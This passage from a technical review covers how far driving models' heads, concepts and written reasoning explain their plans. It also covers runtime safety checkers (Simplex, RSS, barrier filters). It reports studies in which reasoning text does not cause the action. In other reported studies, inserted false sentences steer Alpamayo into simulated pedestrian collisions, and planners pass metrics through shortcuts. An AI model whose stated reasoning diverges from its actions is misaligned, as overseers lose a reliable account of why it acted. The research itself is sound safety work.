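A planner can score well on recordings without using most of the scene. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that planners using only the car's own state, such as its speed, could match the best published results on nuScenes. This is possible because the car drives straight ahead in most of the recordings.

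Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second. A planner that ignores the cameras and assumes a constant speed predicts that the car will be 30 metres ahead after three seconds. In 99 scenes out of 100, this is off by 0.3 metres. In the hundredth, a pedestrian steps out, and the human driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared and covers only 16.5 metres. The planner is off by 13.5 metres and would have hit her. Its average error is still only 0.43 metres, lower than that of a planner that responds to the pedestrian but is off by 0.5 metres in every scene.

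Closed-loop tests expose the problem. In results listed by Zhang and colleagues, AD-MLP, a small network that plans from the car's own motion without perception, completed none of the 220 Bench2Drive routes. Its path error on the benchmark's recordings was also high, at 3.64 metres against 0.73 for UniAD, so recordings with enough difficult manoeuvres can reveal the shortcut too. But UniAD completed only 16.4% of the routes, so a low path error is weak evidence of good driving even for a planner that uses perception.

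*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* also lists planners that use shortcuts other than speed, such as copying the driver's previous action or depending heavily on the target point from the navigation system. *Driving on Memory* (2026) cites a planner that scored well on recordings by following the centre line of a lane while largely ignoring other road users.

These shortcuts can make a parallel head misleading. If developers add an accurate detector to a planner that mostly continues at its current speed, the system will have a correct object list and a low path error. An engineer could easily conclude that the car detects the pedestrian and drives accordingly, when the detection does not actually guide the driving.

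Researchers have tried to prevent this in several ways, including by changing the test. According to *Driving on Memory*, NAVSIM excludes scenes that a constant-velocity planner could handle, and uses a short simulation instead of measuring the distance to the human's path. A planner that uses only the car's own state still gets some benefit from that information on NAVSIM, but no longer competes with planners that use sensors.

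Tang and colleagues changed the network, arguing that many designs mix the car's own motion into the scene features too early, so the planner can rely on that motion without using the rest of the scene. Their system, AdaptiveAD, has two branches. One encodes the scene without the car's motion, detects objects and lanes, and plans from them. The other plans using the car's motion, without explicit detection. A final stage combines the two plans. Leaving out the car's motion can blur moving objects in the scene branch, so the researchers also train that branch to imitate the other branch's sharper features.

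They report much less reliance on the car's own speed. But the final stage can still favour the motion branch, and a correct object list from the scene branch doesn't show when that happens. Engineers might learn more by comparing the two branches' plans. If the scene branch's plan brakes for a pedestrian and the final plan doesn't, they know to check how the final stage combined the two.

Huang and colleagues train the planner to follow the lane centre instead of the human driver's path wherever the network's own map head finds a lane centre close to that path. They do this because human paths include habits and small control errors that the planner can't predict from the scene. With this change and the overlap penalty, their system completed 48.6% of the Bench2Drive routes. VAD, a planner with a similar basic design, completed 15%, although the systems also differ in other ways. The method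 ties the plan more closely to the readable outputs, but it also passes their errors on to the plan. If the map head misplaces a lane during training, the planner may learn to follow the misplaced lane, and the two outputs will agree even though both are wrong.

### Waymo's explicit objects

The parts of the hybrid design that Waymo published in December 2025 exchange *embeddings*, learned vectors without assigned meanings. The model also produces what Waymo calls "compact, materialized structured representations", such as objects, their attributes and road elements.

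In Waymo's system, one encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects and embeddings. A second encoder, based on Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera data. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do, draws a map and generates the car's path. Waymo trains large versions of these models, then trains smaller ones with the same structure to imitate them and run in the car.

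This is closer to a serial connection than to a bottleneck, because the decoder also receives the embeddings. It is unclear from the description how much the path depends on the listed objects. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, and the Gemini-based encoder sends a signal that makes the car turn round or take another route. An engineer who looked only at objects and lanes would see a clear lane and an unexplained U-turn, unless the log also contained that signal in readable form.

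The objects are useful even when they don't explain the path. If the list contains a pedestrian and the path runs through her position, software can detect the conflict regardless of why the planner chose that path, and Waymo has a separate validation layer for checking paths. The company also uses the structured outputs to simulate traffic efficiently and to score driving during training, so it has a commercial reason to keep them accurate. But the objects and the embeddings come from the same encoder, so if that encoder misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, she may be missing from both.

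### Explaining a plan through concepts

A *concept bottleneck* makes a network base its decision on concepts that people understand, usually ones that experts chose in advance (MIT, *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, 2026). In September 2026, researchers from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published a version for driving, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), in *Nature*.

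CW-Net sits in the middle of an existing learned planner and converts the planner's hidden representation into concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". The last part of the planner must use these concepts to choose a path. The team trained CW-Net on 130 million scenes, each labelled with several concepts, and also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. Tomov (2026), who works at Motional and co-wrote the CW-Net paper, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that its driving performance was within 1% of leading planners'.

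The team tested CW-Net in a real car with a safety driver, using an experimental planner with known weaknesses. The car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle". There was no such vehicle, but the concept helped explain that the planner had stopped for something that wasn't there.

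In another test, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist. The car's other software had detected the cyclist correctly, but CW-Net's display showed that the planner wasn't using this information. MIT News reports that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a backup system had braked. An engineer who checked only whether the cyclist was on the list of detected objects and whether the car stopped would have found nothing wrong. After seeing the display, the safety driver took more care around the cyclist.

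Tomov calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the planner acts only on the concepts. That is an advantage over a parallel head, but its value depends on how well the concepts describe what passes through the bottleneck. A few labels can't specify a path around a cyclist to within centimetres. If the planner gets the missing detail from small differences in the concept scores, the display omits part of the reason for the path. "Close to cyclist" also gives no distance, so engineers can't use it in a braking calculation.

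The explanations apply to the planner with CW-Net inside it. The original planner could act differently in rare scenes, including the ones that cause crashes, even though the two differ by less than 1% in average performance. If a company ran the original planner in its cars and used CW-Net only to investigate crashes afterwards, the concepts might explain a decision that the original planner never made.

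In a larger online study with scenes from Las Vegas, the explanations helped people without special training predict what the car would do. This is evidence that the display is useful, but the study didn't measure how completely the concepts account for each path.

### What the heads cost

A detection head needs training images in which people or software have marked the objects, and a map head needs marked lanes. Developers moved to end-to-end training partly to avoid this labeling. Concepts need labels too, as CW-Net's 130 million scenes show.

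Auxiliary heads also use computing power. By keeping only the detection head and speeding up other parts, Holtz and colleagues trained their system for NAVSIM in 570 GPU hours, about a tenth of what PARA-Drive needed. Their system also scored slightly higher, 86.6 against 84.0. In a moving car, extra heads take time and processing capacity that the planner could use.

Developers accepted these drawbacks partly because the heads helped the network learn useful features, but that reason is getting weaker. In *ReDrive*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder on unlabelled driving videos by having it predict hidden parts of each clip. They then trained the encoder and a planner together with a part that predicts the features of the next few frames, and removed that part for driving. The resulting system has no object list or map. It scored 91.0 on NAVSIM, compared with 90.3 for the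 best system with perception heads in their comparison.

This shows that a developer can reach a top score without auxiliary heads. It doesn't show that heads make driving worse, because the margin is small and the systems differ in their sensors and training data. For a company that cares only about such scores, a head is an added expense whose only benefit is oversight.

The evidence so far suggests that a full bottleneck may reduce driving performance less than one might expect, given that it discards everything the readable outputs leave out. CW-Net stayed within 1% of leading planners, and *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* replaces the learned planner with complete textbook planners and reports that they sometimes drive better. A textbook planner can't use learned features, so it needs explicit quantities that an engineer can also read.

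### Testing whether the head and the plan move together

Engineers can test whether a head gives any information about the plan by changing the scene and recording how the head's output and the plan change. In a simulator, they could move a pedestrian from the kerb into the car's lane and leave everything else the same.

| Head's output | Plan | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves her into the lane | Brakes | Both respond to her |
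| Moves her into the lane | Doesn't change | The planner isn't using what the head reports |
| Leaves her at the kerb | Brakes | The planner uses information that the head doesn't report |
| Leaves her at the kerb | Doesn't change | The encoder may have lost the change before it reached either |

The first row doesn't prove that the plan depends on the quantity in the head. In a parallel network, the head might use the pedestrian's outline while the planner uses her shadow, and both outputs would change when she moves. Engineers can test for this by keeping the images fixed and changing only the features the head uses to read her position. If the head's output changes and the plan doesn't, the planner relies on something else. The test requires scenes where the plan should change, because a car already stopped at a red light doesn't need to respond to her.

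Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, automated part of this test for planners that represent each detected object as a separate vector. The researchers, from the carmaker Geely and the Xinwei Institute of Artificial Intelligence, replace one object's vector with a neutral one and measure how far the planned path moves:

*rᵢ* = ‖plan with object *i* − plan without object *i*‖

They divide this by the largest value in the scene, so the most influential object has an influence *Iᵢ* of 1. Then they use each object's position, speed and class to estimate how plausible it is that the object could affect the car. This plausibility, *ρᵢ*, is high for an object in the car's path or about to enter it, and close to zero for a parked vehicle off to the side. Apart from a correction for differences between driving conditions, the score for suspicious influence is *Iᵢ*(1 − *ρᵢ*).

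Suppose removing the pedestrian and removing a parked van change the path equally, so both have an influence of 1. If the pedestrian's plausibility is 0.8 and the van's is 0, the pedestrian scores 0.2 and the van scores 1. The method flags the van. A fixed rule also prevents it from flagging any object with high enough plausibility.

In tests of the SparseDrive planner on nuScenes, objects that could plausibly affect the car influenced its planned path 9.5 times as much, on average, as objects that couldn't. In some scenes, however, the most influential irrelevant object moved the path as much as a real hazard did. When Guo and colleagues removed the flagged objects' influence, the standard path error changed by less than 0.1 metres, so developers who rely on that error would not have noticed that the planner depended on those objects.

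The researchers also found that deleting low-plausibility objects and checking whether the plan stays the same is a poor test of the repair. The repair has already removed the influence of those objects, so deleting them changes nothing, and a crude filter that removes every low-plausibility object gets a perfect score. They therefore built an artificial benchmark in which they fixed in advance which objects mattered. On a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false ones, the method scored 0.92 and the next-best method scored 0.50.

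Real streets are less clear-cut than that benchmark. A parked van can't hit the car, but a careful driver slows down beside it because someone may step out from behind it, as happens in the opening example. The method would classify that caution as a mistake, and its repair would remove it. The test also works only on objects the network has detected. If the head misses the pedestrian, there is no vector to remove, and an audit of every listed object can find no errors even though the car is driving towards her.

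## Does a policy's written reasoning show why it acted?

Some driving VLAs write a short explanation before they output a path. For the pedestrian in the opening example, such a model might write "slow down to yield to the pedestrian" and then plan to brake. An engineer could save these explanations and read them after a crash, like a planner's log. But a planner in a modular car can act only on the quantities it receives. The part of a VLA that generates the path usually has access to the camera images as well as the explanation, so the explanation can match the action without having influenced it.

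### How Alpamayo produces its reasons

NVIDIA's Alpamayo takes in camera images and the car's recent motion. Its language model outputs a sentence that NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". A second network, the action expert, then generates a path for the next six seconds.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how the company built the training sentences. People or labelling software find the moment when the recorded driver made a decision and label it from a fixed list that includes yielding and changing lanes. They then note what led to the decision, using only what was visible beforehand, and write a sentence that combines the decision with its causes. These rules correct faults in older datasets, where explanations cited sunny weather or events that hadn't happened yet.

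NVIDIA presents the sentences as readable reasons for the car's decisions and a possible basis for safety checks during driving. Some outside engineers assume that the sentences are linked to the car's actions. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), for example, describes the reasoning as "correctly reflected in the trajectory generation".

The architecture doesn't guarantee that a policy's written reasoning shows why it acted. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert draws on the language model's stored values for the images and motion history as well as for the reasoning sentence. The images and motion history can therefore affect the path without going through the sentence, so researchers have to keep the images fixed and change the sentence to find out whether the path depends on it.

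### Training models without the reasoning

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) took a less direct approach. They built a set of about 50,000 driving scenes with written reasoning, trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different inputs removed, and scored three seconds of driving.

| What the model used | Closed-loop score | Open-loop score |
|---|---|---|
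| Images, navigation and vehicle state, reasoning | 92.4 | 92.6 |
| Images, navigation and vehicle state | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Navigation and vehicle state only | 92.5 | 92.9 |
| Images and reasoning only | 79.2 | 54.6 |

Removing the reasoning barely affected planning performance, while removing the navigation and vehicle-state inputs greatly reduced it. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan.

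The table supports only the conclusion that a model can learn to score equally well without reasoning. A model that does write reasoning might still rely on it. The scenes in Song and colleagues' test also gave reasoning little to contribute. A model without cameras did as well as one with them, so most scenes apparently required no knowledge of the surroundings. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* reports that planning with reasoning was up to 12% more accurate in difficult cases than planning without it. That doesn't show that the model relies on its reasoning, because the sentences could have improved accuracy by helping the network learn better features.

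In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) make the first of these objections, arguing that Song and colleagues compared differently trained models and never edited the reasoning of a fixed one. That is a fair criticism of the table, but Song and colleagues also ran a small test of this kind. They replaced the decision in a trained model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the closed-loop score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. Replacing the images with a contradictory scene had just as little effect, so this model's driving seems to have depended on neither the written decision nor the images.

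Another of their tests shows how such a text could mislead an investigator. They mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and kept the images the same. The planned manoeuvre switched sides, but in every output they inspected, the written reasoning still supported the original direction.

### Five contradictory explanations for one scene

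In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) inserted false reasoning into four models: two driving VLAs, Alpamayo-1.5 and OpenREAD, and two general vision-language models. In the test scene, the car is accelerating straight through a green light. The five inserted explanations called for caution because of a pedestrian, emergency braking for a red light, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn.

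With the camera images available, the five paths stayed bunched together for all four models. They should have spread out if the path depended on the text. OpenREAD's paths began to separate when the researchers hid the images, and separated clearly when they also hid the motion history. Alpamayo-1.5's paths didn't separate even then. The researchers call the reasoning "ornamental".

One scene is a very small sample, and a clear green light may outweigh almost any sentence. The result with everything hidden is also odd, because the text was then nearly the only information the model had about the scene. It could mean that Alpamayo-1.5 never uses its text, or that the researchers inserted the text incorrectly.

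### Editing the reasoning of finished models

Manalu and colleagues tested four driving models on hundreds of recorded scenes. They edited each model's own text, kept the images and random seed the same, and measured how far the path moved. Any change of wording can shift a path slightly, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning:

effect of an edit = *D*(path after the edit, original path) − *D*(path after a paraphrase, original path)

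Here *D* is the average distance between two paths. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the results in metres.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision taken from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
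| Alpamayo-1.5 | less than 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

Removing the text changed AutoVLA's and ORION's paths more than changing the decision in it did. Replacing AutoVLA's text with meaningless characters also had a larger effect than changing the decision, moving the path by 0.44 metres. For Alpamayo-1.5, deleting the sentence had no more effect than paraphrasing it, but a wrong decision moved the path by well over half a metre. The images apparently contain enough information for Alpamayo-1.5 to plan its usual path, but a false sentence can change that path.

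Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak because changing the written decision in Alpamayo-1.5 had at most 19% of the effect of blanking its cameras. That comparison is demanding, since a car that perfectly follows an edit from "nudge right" to "nudge left" might move by only a metre or so. The measure also leaves out direction, so a path that moves 0.6 metres the wrong way counts as much as one that moves 0.6 metres in the direction the new text specifies.

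In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) tested whether sentences inserted into Alpamayo-1.5 made it plan to drive a shorter or longer distance on an empty road in the CARLA simulator. A sentence about a pedestrian ahead cut the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 metres, and an instruction to accelerate increased it by 0.08 metres. The effects added up in closed-loop driving. After 5.9 seconds of repeated sentences about a stopped car that wasn't there, the simulated car had travelled 20 metres less than it otherwise would have.

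They then put obstacles on the simulated road and kept inserting a false statement that the road was clear. The car stopped every time without the statement, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four. It still stopped for a car blocking the lane. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real roads, so CARLA's artificial images probably weakened its vision and made the text more influential than it would be in a real car.

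These two studies contradict the finding that Alpamayo-1.5's text does not affect its driving. They are better evidence because they used many scenes or repeated runs, and both teams checked their insertion method by putting the model's own text back in. In the Uber tests, reinserting that text did not change the planned path at all.

### Agreement and dependence can come apart

ORION's written explanations would pass a simple consistency check. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the speed change ORION stated was compatible with the one it made 74 to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and distance. Inserting a text that made ORION slow down shortened its planned path by 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened the path by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres. The text therefore affects ORION's path, but not through its meaning.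 ORION's explanations and actions probably agree because both depend on the same images.

Manalu and colleagues found that in 155 scenes where Alpamayo-1.5's unedited text gave a direction, left or right, its path ended on the stated side in only 71. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes, although changing its stated decision has little effect on the path. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which may determine both the text and the path.

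Some of Alpamayo's mismatches may be harmless. If the car nudges right around a truck on a road that bends left, the path can end on the left even though the car did what the text described. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar problem with speed, where the text still called for slowing after the car had already slowed to a crawl. But these mismatches would still trigger the safety checks NVIDIA has in mind. A monitor that compared the stated direction with the end of the path would have raised an alarm in 84 of the 155 scenes.

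### Rewarding agreement

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model to match its reasoning and actions. The model produces several outputs, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Chembu and colleagues describe Alpamayo's reward as having separate parts for the quality of the reasoning, its consistency with the path, and the path itself. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning improved consistency by 37%.

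That figure measures how well the path and the sentence agree, and training can raise it by changing either one. The only way to tell whether the path now follows the sentence is to edit the sentence and see whether the path changes to match.

The best available comparison is between Alpamayo-1.5, which had this training, and the public version of Alpamayo-R1, which according to Manalu and colleagues did not. In the Uber tests, inserted sentences had three to five times less effect on Alpamayo-R1 than on Alpamayo-1.5. In Manalu and colleagues' tests, a decision taken from another scene moved Alpamayo-R1's path by 0.07 metres and Alpamayo-1.5's by 0.48 metres. The reward may have made the path depend more on the text, but Nguyen and colleagues note that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. On the left-or-right measure, Alpamayo-1.5's agreement was no better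 than Alpamayo-R1's (46% against 49%).

Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and saw no benefit, but they rewarded accurate positions and speeds and the correct output format, not consistency.

Making the path depend on the text also makes errors in the text more dangerous, as the collisions with pedestrians show. It may also make the model worse at reasoning about cause and effect. Alpamayo-1.5 correctly answered only 37% of Chembu and colleagues' questions about cause and effect in driving scenes, compared with 71% for Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from the family Alpamayo-1.5 was built on. They suspect the consistency reward caused the gap, because it penalises explanations that don't fit typical driving. But they compared only three models, which were trained differently, and didn't retrain any of them to test this guess.

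### Short commands instead of sentences

In *XCoT-VLA* (2026), the Chinese carmaker XPeng replaces reasoning sentences with two to six labels from a fixed vocabulary. A right turn near a pedestrian might produce labels for preparing to turn right, slowing down and yielding to a hazard. Software derives the training labels from the scene and the path the human driver took. The path generator receives the labels along with the images.

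Engineers can check such labels more easily than free text because each label has a defined meaning. The labels are also faster to produce. XPeng estimates that, for the longest inputs on a data-centre chip, generating the labels takes at most 66 milliseconds, which is within the 83-millisecond limit, while a long written explanation takes 307 milliseconds.

The labels also improved accuracy on recordings. In lane changes, the average sideways error at the end of a six-second path fell from 1.62 metres without reasoning to 0.65 with the labels. Ordinary written reasoning reduced it to 0.77, so the new format accounts for only a small part of the gain.

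XPeng's path generator probably uses the labels, because during training it receives the correct ones, which contain information about the driver's choice that the images may not show, such as a decision to overtake. But the generator can also use the images directly, and the paper doesn't report what happens when a label changes and the images stay the same. Its evidence shows that training with labels helps, but not that the car slows down *because* of the label for slowing down. XPeng could test this by replacing that label with the one for keeping speed and measuring the new path.

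### What an investigator can infer

Suppose a car with a model like Alpamayo hits a pedestrian, and the last sentence in its log is "keep speed since the lane ahead is clear". The language model produced that sentence before the path, so nobody made it up after the crash, but this doesn't establish that the car kept its speed for that reason.

Investigators who can replay the model on the saved sensor data could run it twice from that moment, once with its written reasoning deleted and once with that reasoning replaced by a correct sentence about yielding to the pedestrian.

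| Sentence deleted | Correct sentence inserted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Brakes | The false sentence overrode what the images showed |
| Doesn't brake | Brakes | The images alone weren't enough, but the path responds to the text |
| Doesn't brake | Doesn't brake | The sentence probably made little difference |
| Brakes | Doesn't brake | The path responds to the presence or wording of text more than to its meaning |

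They would need to repeat the runs with paraphrases and different random seeds. Even an unambiguous result in the first row would not explain why the language model described the lane as clear.

Without a rerun of the model, the text is better evidence of what the model detected than of why it acted. When Manalu and colleagues edited images to remove an object that a model had cited, the new text no longer cited it, but the new path didn't always match the new text. Still, an investigator can't rely on the text as a list of objects. In the Uber tests, 3 to 21% of the Alpamayo models' outputs for pedestrian scenes named things that weren't there. When a crossing pedestrian was less than 10 metres away, Alpamayo-1.5 left the pedestrian out of its text about 38% of the time, so an omission doesn't prove that the model failed to detect someone.

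The policy's written reasoning also rarely includes distances or speeds that could be used to calculate braking, and vision-language models state speeds much less accurately than probes can read them. If the public record of a crash contains only the written reasoning, outsiders can compare it with what the car did, but they can't test whether it influenced the car's actions.

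## Can an independent checker make up for a policy nobody can inspect?

Engineers can decide whether a car should carry out an action without knowing why the policy proposed it. They do this with an *independent checker*, a separate component that can reject or replace the policy's proposals. The checker can be simple enough to verify even when the policy is far too large. But it needs its own information about the scene, and it helps much less if it tends to fail when the policy does.

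### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is called *Simplex*. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Lui Sha, one of the paper's co-authors, who described it in 2001. A Simplex system has a capable controller that nobody can verify, a simpler one that engineers have verified, and a rule for switching between them. In a car, the capable controller could be an end-to-end policy, and the simpler one could only brake to a stop.

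The rule has to reject an action while the simple controller can still prevent a crash. In the earlier braking example, a car at 15 metres per second needs 26.25 metres to stop. Suppose the checker runs ten times a second, a pedestrian is standing 30 metres ahead, and the policy keeps proposing to hold the car's speed. The first step would leave 28.5 metres and the second 27, so the checker accepts both. The third would leave 25.5 metres, too little to stop in, so the checker rejects it and brakes while the pedestrian is still 27 metres away.

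Every action the checker accepts leaves the car in a state from which it can still brake safely, so the same reasoning applies at the next step. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) gives the general conditions for this reasoning to hold. The system must start in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, and the checker must replace every action that fails the test.

The argument does not depend on how the policy works, so the proof still holds even if developers retrain the policy every week. Retraining does, however, put the evidence from millions of test miles in doubt.

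### A minimum following distance

Following another car is harder than stopping for a stationary pedestrian, because the car ahead needs some distance to stop too. Researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Its minimum following distance is

*d* = [*v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*b*₂)]₊

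*v*₁ is the speed of the rear car and *v*₂ the speed of the front car. The rear car takes a time *ρ* to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*₁. The front car brakes at a rate of at most *b*₂. The brackets with a plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero. If the object ahead is stationary and the rear car doesn't accelerate, the formula reduces to the stopping distance used above.

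Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b*₁ = 6 and *b*₂ = 8 metres per second squared. The minimum distance is 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres.

When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must make the RSS "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b*₁ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A checker can turn this into a limit on the acceleration the policy may command. With several vehicles nearby, it calculates a limit for each and applies the strictest. The Mobileye researchers prove that a car following the rule never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the RSS rules, including one for cars driving towards each other.

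The guarantee depends on the assumed numbers. If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 8, the safe distance rises from 22 metres to 27, and a car following at 22 metres may hit it. The rear car can't measure the front car's brakes. If it had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, it would have to stay 47 metres back, which the Mobileye researchers acknowledge would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the assumed values.

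Road conditions matter even more. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 2 metres per second squared while the front car still has grip, the distance rises to 95.5 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that using the same worst-case distance on icy hills and dry flat roads would produce a car that few people want to use. If the checker adjusts the distance to the conditions instead, it has to estimate how slippery the road is.

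### Changing an action as little as possible

Simplex replaces a bad action with a completely different one. A *control barrier function* lets a checker make a smaller correction. Engineers define a function *h*(*x*) of the robot's state *x* that is positive or zero in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. For an arm near a shelf, *h* could be the distance to the shelf minus a 5-centimetre margin. They describe the robot's motion as *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the action, *f* is how the state would change without it, and *g* is the effect of the action. Then they require

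∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*αh*(*x*)

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes under the action, and *α* is a positive constant that engineers choose. The arm may therefore approach the shelf quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets closer. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) proved that a robot that starts in the safe set stays there if its controller always meets this condition and its commands don't jump abruptly.

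*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the usual form of the filter. Among all the actions that meet the condition, it chooses the one that minimises

‖*u* − *u*(policy)‖²

Suppose the arm is 25 centimetres from the shelf, so *h* is 0.2 metres, and *α* is 2 per second. The arm may approach at no more than 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 metres per second. If the policy proposes moving at 0.5 metres per second towards the shelf and 0.3 sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.4 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. When *h* has fallen to 0.02 metres, the approach limit is 0.04 metres per second.

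Computers can solve this kind of problem quickly. Ames and colleagues cite controllers of a similar form that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and model cars. In their own cruise-control example, keeping a safe distance is a strict requirement, and the driver's chosen speed is a preference the controller can give up.

The filter can't always find a permitted action. With *α* at 20, the arm could still be moving at 0.5 metres per second when *h* was only 2.5 centimetres, and it would have to slow down at 10 metres per second squared. If its motors can manage only 5, no action satisfies the filter and stays within the motors' limit. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the states in which a permitted action always exists, for systems simple enough to describe with linear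 equations.

A filter can also leave a robot stuck. Suppose a policy steers an arm straight at a mug with a bottle in the way. The filter removes the forward movement and the policy proposes no sideways movement, so the arm stops in front of the bottle. It is safe by the filter's definition, but it never reaches the mug. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses when such unwanted resting points appear.

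### Explicit perception returns

Both rules need quantities that an end-to-end policy may not output. The following-distance rule needs the gap between the two cars and their speeds, and the barrier condition needs the distance to the shelf. Engineers could get these from an auxiliary head or a probe (ProbeAct's barrier filter uses a probe), but if the policy fails to detect a pedestrian, these readings will probably omit her too. A checker meant to catch such errors needs its own sensors, or at least its own detector, so the object list that developers removed from the driving software returns in the checker.

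The checker's detector has an easier job than a modular car's perception system, because it can treat a pedestrian, a cyclist and a fallen tree alike. Bansal and colleagues build on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which uses lidar and a conventional geometric algorithm to detect that *something* is there. They can guarantee detection of an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

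where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With illustrative values of *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.3 metres, the guarantee covers a child 0.9 metres tall from 60 metres away, but an object half a metre tall only from 20 metres. With the brakes in the earlier example, the car could travel at 24 metres per second and still stop for the child. To be sure of stopping for the smaller object, it would have to stay below about 12.8 metres per second (46 km/h).

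Lidar geometry doesn't reveal which lane an obstacle is in unless the checker also has the lane boundaries. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) argues that checkers that never use learned outputs are much too conservative for tasks that depend on learned perception. Perception Simplex has this problem because it treats everything in its field of view as if it were in the car's path, and its only response is a full stop.

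### Letting the checker use some of the policy's outputs

*Synergistic Simplex* reduces unnecessary stops by giving the checker a few of the policy's intermediate outputs. Bansal and colleagues used TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model that uses camera and lidar data and also outputs detected objects and lanes. Their checker finds obstacles with its own lidar detector, then uses the model's lane boundaries to decide how to respond. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything beyond that.

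To choose which outputs the checker may use, the researchers drew a graph of how errors can pass from one function to another. The checker is meant to catch mistakes in obstacle detection, so it can't use anything that feeds into the model's obstacle detector or depends on its output. Otherwise a single error could make both wrong. It may use lane boundaries because, in the graph, neither lane detection nor obstacle detection feeds into the other.

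The team tested the design in the CARLA simulator, with ten runs for each combination. To imitate the model missing an obstacle, they recorded its actions on an empty road and replayed them after adding an obstacle.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle near the car's lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
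| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In the first test, the car never finished its route with either checker, because the run ended when the car stopped. The second test therefore used a checker that sends the obstacle's location to the planner and requests a new path before braking. TransFuser++ can't process such a request, so this test used a different planner in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 routes and had no collisions.

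These results show that lane information can prevent many unnecessary stops when the car detects the lanes correctly. The researchers didn't test faulty lane detection, because they assumed correct lane detection, working sensors and obstacles that don't move towards the car or across its path. They argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe whether or not its checker uses the lanes.

That argument is weaker for an end-to-end model than for a modular one. The model's lane and obstacle outputs can share an encoder even if neither feeds into the other, so an image full of glare could corrupt both. The lidar detector might then find the obstacle that the model missed, but the checker could use the corrupted lane output, place the obstacle in the wrong lane and only release the throttle.

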